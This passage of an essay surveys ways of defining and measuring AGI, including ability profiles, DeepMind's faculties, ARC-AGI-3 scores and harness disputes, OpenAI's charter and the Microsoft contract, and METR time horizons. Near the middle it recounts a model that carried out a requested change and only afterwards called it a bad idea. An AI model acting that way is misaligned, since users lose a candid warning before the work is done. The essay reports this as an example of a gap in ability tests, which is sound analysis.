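Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 57% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because the 24% figure and the puzzle scores measure different things, and the scores would not have been close to 24% if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

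The better argument is that some abilities depend on others. Someone who reasons well but cannot retain anything will struggle with any project that lasts weeks. But the other abilities don't depend equally on each of the ten. A deaf person with full marks on everything except auditory processing would get zero by the geometric mean and less than 40% on Fourati's measure, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. A good formula would reflect which abilities the others rely on, and neither adding nor multiplying the scores does that.

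The right method also depends on what the score is for. Coey notes in *On Jaggedness* that a system's best performance matters most when one success is enough, as with a single correct proof, and its worst when one failure could be catastrophic. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties but do not combine the scores into a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The researchers leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring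 it separately.

They propose testing in three stages.

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have met them in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.
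3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats, and how uncertain that figure is.

The second stage addresses a gap in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, who published no human scores alongside GPT-5's. Without them, readers cannot tell how many well-educated adults would reach 100%. It may be very few, since by their account 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree requires.

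Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would amount to AGI. They expect a system that scores below the sample's median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. The profiles they show are hypothetical, and no real system has a published profile.

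### What the 2026 models might score

Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models under any of these frameworks. In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and DeepMind's framework still lacked many of the tests it needed. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 contest to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

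The nearest substitute uses a different set of abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for several systems and found that their profiles had much the same shape. These systems' profiles were still jagged. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest capabilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight were among the weakest. Google's two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall.

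Newer models would probably score above zero on some of the tests where GPT-5 scored zero. Card sorting looks the most likely, since GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can work out unstated rules. Visual reasoning may have improved too. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, against a human average of 64%. But those puzzles differ from the mental rotation and folding tasks in the Hendrycks tests, and neither Gemini model is a successor to GPT-5.

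Long-term memory storage matters most and is the hardest to judge. The test questions include "Can you remind me what our grocery list is?" and a request to summarize the ending of a draft shared the day before. A harness that saves notes and adds them to the model's input could plausibly handle many of these. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a harness to beat GPT-5's profile, especially on memory, but not to reach 100% on every ability.

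Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not give such a system full credit. They call workarounds that use a strength to cover for a weakness "capability contortions". One example is feeding a model enormous amounts of text because it can't store anything. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer something like an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. They admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

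The practical test is probably whether a system can use its notes to draw on last month's experience as flexibly as a colleague would. If it can, it is hard to see why the storage method should matter. A system that can only look up sentences it happened to save can pass the grocery-list question without having the ability the question was meant to detect.

The effect of this again depends on the formula. If a system had GPT-5's profile but scored 3 out of 10 on memory storage, its total would be 60% instead of 57%, while its geometric mean would be about 54% instead of zero. Full marks for memory storage, avoiding made-up facts, card sorting and visual reasoning would bring the total to only 74%. Much of the remainder is for sound, images and speed, which matter less to most people who ask whether AGI has arrived.

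### Which people to compare with

The comparison group can change the answer as much as the formula does. The median adult can't translate a contract from Finnish into Portuguese at all, so almost any attempt by a model would be better. A well-educated adult probably can't either, unless they know both languages. A professional translator sets a much higher bar, and the best legal translator alive sets a higher one still. Across all the world's specialized tasks, the median adult sets a very low bar, because nobody has learned most of them.

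Writers can easily slip from one comparison group to another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AGI to mean the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI. But the Levels define Competent by the median *skilled* adult, which is a much tougher standard for a task like the contract.

Todd defends the tougher standard by arguing that employers hire specialists, so beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting. That is a good reason if the question is whether AI can replace workers. It is less persuasive as a reason to define human-level intelligence that way. No single person is a skilled translator, surgeon and programmer, so a system could fall short of the professionals in all three fields and still have broader abilities than anyone alive. A commenter on Todd's post raised a further problem, that people's abilities vary enormously with the tools and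 time they have.

It also matters how many abilities a system must have. Competent AGI requires competence at most tasks, while the middle profile in Burnell and colleagues' scheme requires it in all ten faculties. A system that forgot everything overnight might beat skilled adults at most short tasks but fall below the median high-school graduate on memory. It could then qualify as Competent AGI and still fail the middle profile, even though that profile compares it with a less skilled group.

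Morris, Altman and colleagues propose a way to measure jaggedness, but its results also depend on the comparison group. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how widely those scores vary. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results, here 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above the average on the contest and 0.47 above it on the puzzles. Its index was therefore 0.91, which indicates a smoother profile.

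They say this is just an illustration, since it uses only two tasks. It also mixes comparison groups, because they describe the mathematics baseline as expert and the puzzle baseline as the general human average. Against ordinary adults, the mathematics scores would presumably stand out much more, and both models would look more jagged. The formula caps scores at 3 standard deviations, which limits how much even a vastly superhuman ability can raise the index.

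### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists trust a mental test because of what it predicts. People who can repeat a long string of digits backwards also tend to do better at other tasks that require holding several things in mind. A language model's success at repeating the digits may predict little about its other abilities, because the digits stay in its input text for as long as it needs them. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but none for reasoning, which would be a strange combination in a person.

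DeepMind's researchers have raised this problem repeatedly. Morris and colleagues warned that psychological tests might not be valid for computers and that someone should check before using them as benchmarks. Morris, Altman and colleagues add that human categories can become an "anthropomorphization trap", in which people focus on human-like strengths and weaknesses and overlook abilities that only machines have.

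Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their definition consists of tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so a tester can reword a question or write a new one to check whether a model has merely memorized the answer. They also treat passing a particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. This deals with memorization, but a model could answer new digit-span questions and still lack the ability the test measures in people. Burnell and colleagues respond by using several kinds of task for each faculty and including doubts about validity in the uncertainty of a score. They also say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real work.

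Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A system that can't report what happened yesterday lacks that ability, whatever "memory" means for a machine. But there are exceptions. GPT-4 scored zero for visual processing because the tested version could not take in images, so the score doesn't measure how well it would have reasoned about them.

A related complaint is that the list of abilities is incomplete. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that made a requested change and then, when asked whether the change had been a good idea, said in effect that it absolutely was not. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the cut they asked for and then tells them it looks awful. It argues that language models lack something most people have, but concedes that this is hard to pin down. Part of it may be metacognition, which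 is one of DeepMind's ten faculties but not a separate category in the Hendrycks list. If so, a model could score 100% on the Hendrycks tests and still carry out a request without first warning that it was a bad idea.

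## AGI defined by how efficiently a system learns

A profile of abilities mostly measures what a system can do on the day of the test, however much preparation it took. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks this is the wrong thing to measure, because skill is only the output of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing.

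### Skill and what it costs

Priors are whatever a system has before it meets a task, such as a strategy its developers wrote in. Experience is its practice on the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those in practice. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

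Chollet measures these quantities by program length, much as Legg and Hutter measure environments, so nobody can calculate their exact values for a real system.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition, provided nobody had built card strategy into it. That condition matters because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge as well as through data. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) notes that evolution does something similar for animals, so an inborn skill is not much evidence of intelligence either. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares the idea to how people think of gifted children, as fast learners rather than "walking encyclopedias".

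Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system can outperform people at familiar work and still fall short of this. For example, a system trained on a million graded tax returns might beat professional accountants. If the government then rewrote the tax code, the accountants could read the new rules, work through a few cases and get most returns right. A system that needed another million graded examples would not be AGI by this definition.

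ARC Prize thought in early 2026 that frontier models were in roughly this position. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that they reason well only where their training covered the subject and answers can be checked exactly, as in programming. It argues that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge in this way. That seems overstated, since someone who knows no chemistry also reasons badly about it. But that person can learn chemistry from a textbook and some exercises, without anyone first building an automatic checker.

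Chollet did not offer his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is sympathetic to it but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficiency. A more practical difficulty is when to start counting experience. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which looks terribly inefficient. Yet a trained model can pick up a shop's stock codes from three examples. It does badly if the count starts at the beginning of training, and may do very well if it starts when the model first meets the task. (People also arrive with decades of experience, and with whatever evolution gave them.)

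### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 uses 135 small video games to measure how efficiently a player learns, starting from first contact with each game. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can use at most five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, things bounce and some things move on purpose. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

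ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones, because it had grown suspicious of scores on its two earlier benchmarks. In those, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had used the puzzles' number-to-color code in its reasoning, though the prompt never mentioned it, which suggested that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Practice on thousands of similar puzzles would make a system look like a faster learner than it is, because the test can't measure earlier practice.

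To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means people collectively. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

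Scores depend on the number of actions. For each level a system completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among testers who finished that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the last is worth a third of the total. Reasoning is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and a model can compute for as long as it likes before each move.

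Because of the square, a system that finished every level but took about 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%. A score of 63% therefore does not mean that a system finished 63% of the games.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Progress was slow at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, after which scores rose very quickly.

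| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The best scores for Fable 5.2 and several other models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list the harness used. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, gave Fable's standard score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and both figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

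The standard column is not perfectly consistent. ARC Prize rewrote the default prompt around the time of Opus 4.8 to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. There was also a dispute in July over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. If it had, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is partly due to the interface. Neither issue comes close to explaining a rise from 0.5% to 79% in eight months.

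ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, on the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out testers who failed the level, so an ordinary person would compare even less well. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

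In September, people were still much cheaper than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score cost about $75 a game, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for about $27 a game. ARC Prize's definition of AGI doesn't specify which resource a system has to use as efficiently as a human. In September, whether Astra met the definition depended on which resource was measured. If costs keep falling at this rate, that choice may soon stop affecting the answer.

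### The model or the model with its memory

The two harnesses differ in what they include in the model's input on the next turn. The standard harness includes the notes the model chooses to write down but discards the private reasoning it produced before acting. The other, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, preserves this reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. When a conversation grows long, the Provider Adapter also replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction.

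OpenAI had complained in July that discarding the reasoning forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out each game again after every move. At the time, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reported that with both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

For Astra, the harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. On the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning turned off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, not of the model. With reasoning off, though, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from better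 handling of the game's history.

It is reasonable to prefer the lower figure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the new games would require, so a harness that manages memory does part of what the test was meant to examine. ARC Prize also had evidence that harnesses can hide a lack of generality. With a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained human insight into some of the games, and the model could not supply that insight for the rest.

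The adapter contains no such insight. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet accepted settings of this kind after OpenAI complained. He allows general settings that are open to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas TNW notes that any developer can call the features it uses. Both may be right, since a rival can pay to use OpenAI's model with these settings but can't attach them to its own model.

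So the higher score is probably the better guide to whether the system people use can learn an unfamiliar game. The lower score is still useful for comparing models. ARC Prize, which now publishes both, believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

If the harness counts as part of one system, it should count for every system. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2%, completed every level with the company's general-purpose harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and ARC Prize warns against treating self-reported scores as evidence of progress toward AGI. But if the claim holds up, much of the ability that people credited to Astra in September already existed in a July model, and the change was partly in the software around the model.

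### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. Its main reason was that the games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and so leave out the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. According to TNW, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This fits the definition, which refers to any skill a human can acquire. Learning 55 puzzle games efficiently is relevant evidence, but learning to run a restaurant kitchen or negotiate a lease is very different.

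*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raised the same worry before Astra, warning that a benchmark like this could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. People also disagree about which aptitude it measures. ARC Prize took the Duke result as evidence that models could perceive the grids well enough for perception not to be what held them back, while *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception affects the scores more than planning does.

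Critics accused ARC Prize of moving the goalposts. intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, argued that a model and harness that score nearly the maximum on the most famous test of progress toward AGI, after its makers had repeatedly made it harder, must effectively be AGI. The newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra: Too Good* described the invention of ever newer tests as a "coping mechanism", though a useful one. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5% with far more computing, which Chollet called a surprising and important step (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed three months later and ARC-AGI-3 a year after that, and a fourth version is due in early 2027.

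The record mostly supports ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025) stated that a high score would not show a system to be AGI, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described the gap it measures as "a moving target" when every model still scored below 1%. ARC Prize even made one change that favored the models, admitting the adapter to its official leaderboard after planning to keep harnesses off it. The publicity was less careful. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as a warning system for AGI, and readers who took that seriously could fairly feel that the warning had come and ARC Prize had ignored it.

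No single test can settle whether a system meets ARC Prize's definition, because there is always another skill to try. As with DeepMind's levels, the case that a system qualifies gets stronger only if testers keep looking for gaps and stop finding them. Testers still find gaps, but the third benchmark lasted about six months. Chollet had expected it to last about a year, according to remarks quoted in the Hacker News discussion.

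### Learning that lasts

The ARC-AGI-3 games test whether a system can learn something in an hour or so, but not whether it still knows it a month later. Continual learning means acquiring knowledge or skills during use and keeping them. People do this constantly, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release.

Some critics argue that current models are not AGI, however well they perform, because acquiring a skill includes keeping it. A model loses a skill it learned in context once the examples are gone. A new employee who had to relearn the job every morning would not have learned it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage for much the same reason.

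*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes the structure a system already has from the rate at which it adds more. A deployed model that has stopped learning adds none, but that does not make its intelligence zero. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who uses ARC Prize's definition and much weaker against someone who defines AGI by present abilities. People with severe amnesia can hardly form new memories, but they may still reason and converse well, and few would say they lack general intelligence.

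A harness that saves notes meets part of the critics' objection. If a firm that manages apartment buildings uses a model for a year, the harness can record which tenant prefers email and which plumber misses appointments in January. Notes work well for facts and rules that someone can state, but less well for judgment, such as sensing which complaints will turn into lawsuits. A human manager learns that from hundreds of cases and could not write it down. The system could save all those cases and reread them, but it would have to find the relevant ones and fit them into its context. A longer context helps, although OpenAI found that a fuller one can slightly impair performance, and summaries lose detail.

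Programs can hold some skills that notes can't. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, ARC Prize observed Astra write one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Astra checked its predictions against what happened. A harness could save such programs and reuse them next year, but they cover only what a model can express in code, and Astra wrote these for one game.

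A system can also learn by changing its weights. In test-time training, it adjusts them on the few examples that come with a new puzzle before answering. A system using this technique scored 53.5% on the private test of the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2024, and a team from Nvidia used it in a small model that won the 2025 contest on the second benchmark with 24%. Accumulating a year of experience is much harder than adapting to one puzzle, though. Training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and a company that let its model change every day would have to keep checking that it was still safe.

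The 2026 results for Astra are evidence that it learns quickly, but not that it retains what it learns. Forrester, which counts Astra as an early form of AGI, concedes that the learning it observed was confined to a single session, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. In ARC-AGI-3, the model's notes last for only one game. Better retention between games might not raise the scores much, because the designers rejected games that were too similar, so that experience with one would be little help in another. This is sensible in a test of how systems handle unfamiliar games, but it leaves out most of what makes a colleague with ten years in the job more useful than a clever newcomer. Testing for lasting learning would require giving systems and people a series of related tasks over several months and checking whether both need less help with the last than with the first.

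## AGI defined by the work a system can do

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" in its charter, which was first published in 2018 and is still on its website. This definition is based on the work a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

### What the charter leaves open

Whether a system outperforms people at "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose desk work takes up 45% of the working hours in an economy but earns 60% of the wages. A system that beat people at all desk work and nothing else would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. Counting tasks wouldn't settle the question either, because the count depends on how finely jobs are divided.

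Unlike DeepMind's levels, the charter does not exclude physical labor. If physical labor counts, the claim that AGI has arrived would require capable robots as well as capable models, because a language model without a body can't lay bricks or lift a patient out of bed. Most people who argue about frontier models seem to assume that only desk work counts, which makes the claim much easier to defend.

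The phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or in what respect. For paid work, the natural comparison is with whoever an employer would otherwise hire. A model that drafts slightly worse contracts than a lawyer, but in two minutes and for a dollar, outperforms the lawyer on speed and price but not on quality.

It is also unclear how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows. Employees have managers, and senior lawyers review junior lawyers' drafts before clients see them. A sensible reading is that the system should need no more supervision than the person it replaces.

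Another difficulty is that the value of work changes once machines can do it. When a task becomes nearly free, people spend their time and money on other things, so "most economically valuable work" could shift toward the work machines still do badly. Fixing the list of work as of a certain date, such as 2018, would avoid this, but the charter gives no date.

OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with good values, and to start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to apply its loose definition of AGI to a rival's future system.

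### The Microsoft contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on the term "AGI". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison (2026), who traces the companies' wording from then on in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

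The charter's wording was too vague for that purpose. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure comes from documents OpenAI gave investors, and none of the company announcements Willison quotes mention it.

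A profit test has a clear unit, but it doesn't measure how general a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising around a fairly narrow product, while a general system might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones. Since the test referred to the *ability* to generate profits, the companies could also have disagreed about whether a system had that ability.

On October 28, 2025 the two companies replaced this arrangement with new terms, which both published (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end the revenue payments between the companies and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. AGI therefore already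 mattered less to the agreement than it had under the older terms.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* noted that the companies had given no public definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no list of its members. A joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, said that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same, so a definition existed but was not public.

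The panel seems never to have had anything to decide. On April 27, 2026, the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* interpret the new terms the same way.

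This is why Brockman could tell reporters in September that the term no longer triggered anything. By then, declaring AGI would neither free OpenAI from payments nor end Microsoft's license. The two companies had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, but they eventually chose to rely on dates instead of AGI, which is some evidence that the definition is hard to use in a contract.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

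The best-known measure of how much work a model can do on its own comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each model on the same tasks in a harness. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

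In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four in 2024.

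METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a 27-hour horizon measure the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

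To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. In simplified form it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 80% gives t = h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter than h.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. Extrapolating the same curve to higher reliability would put GPT-5's 95% horizon at under four minutes, if the curve still holds there. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

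The drop was similar for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Its horizon was about 16 hours at 50% success, the longest that METR's tasks could then measure reliably. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. If the newest models' horizons fell by the same proportion as these two models' did, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 5 to 7 hours, though the new tasks differ from the old ones and the proportion may too.

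Estimates at this length are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend over several years is much more certain than the figure for any one model.

### Whether half the time is good enough

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. He is clearly right about many jobs, such as pharmacy, where filling only half of prescriptions correctly would be unacceptable.

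The cost of a failure depends on how easy it is to spot. Suppose a firm pays a person $400 to do a task. A model can attempt it for $20 and succeeds half the time, and checking the result costs $50. If the firm tries the model first and has a person redo the failures, the average cost is $20 + $50 + $200, or $270, so the firm saves money. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the average cost rises to $620, which is more than paying a person to do the task from the start. Code with good tests is like the first case, while advice on a complicated inheritance may be closer to the second.

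The 50% is also an average over different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks were which could rely on the model for some of them. (This is how managers treat people, too.)

A comparison with humans also needs the human failure rate. METR bases its task lengths on the people who finished, so the time horizon alone does not show whether a model failed more often than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that the newest models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. For that kind of task, "outperform humans" now looks like a fair description.

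It is harder to tell how much other work resembles METR's tasks. METR says an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks suit someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, whereas most professionals rely on years of context. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences that METR has acknowledged: software can score the answers automatically, the tasks involve no other people or agents, and few of them limit resources or carry severe penalties for mistakes. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

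In its November update, METR added tasks that depend more on judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Results on real work

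The most direct evidence about real work comes from inside the AI companies. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarizes OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' assignments. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and worst at writing the software that serves models to users (25%). OpenAI also warned that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must spend a lot of effort correcting.

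A 50% horizon on these assignments would be around two or three hours, far less than 27 hours. The gap looks larger at an 80% success rate. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that the horizons predicted from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

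The models' shortcomings explain only part of this gap. Naam notes that an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the people whose work METR times, so a task that takes a researcher 16 minutes could be much longer on METR's scale. Researchers also give agents some vague or impossible requests, which Naam tried to adjust for. Such requests would lower success rates even on short tasks, and improving the model would do little to help. This may be why Naam sees slow growth at 80% success while OpenAI's agents have more than doubled their success rate on assignments of four to eight hours.

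Outside tests of professional work give mixed results.

- Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own office. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met the standard Epoch sets for employees.
- GDPx has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from a best score of 12% when the benchmark launched on November 1.
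- On AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

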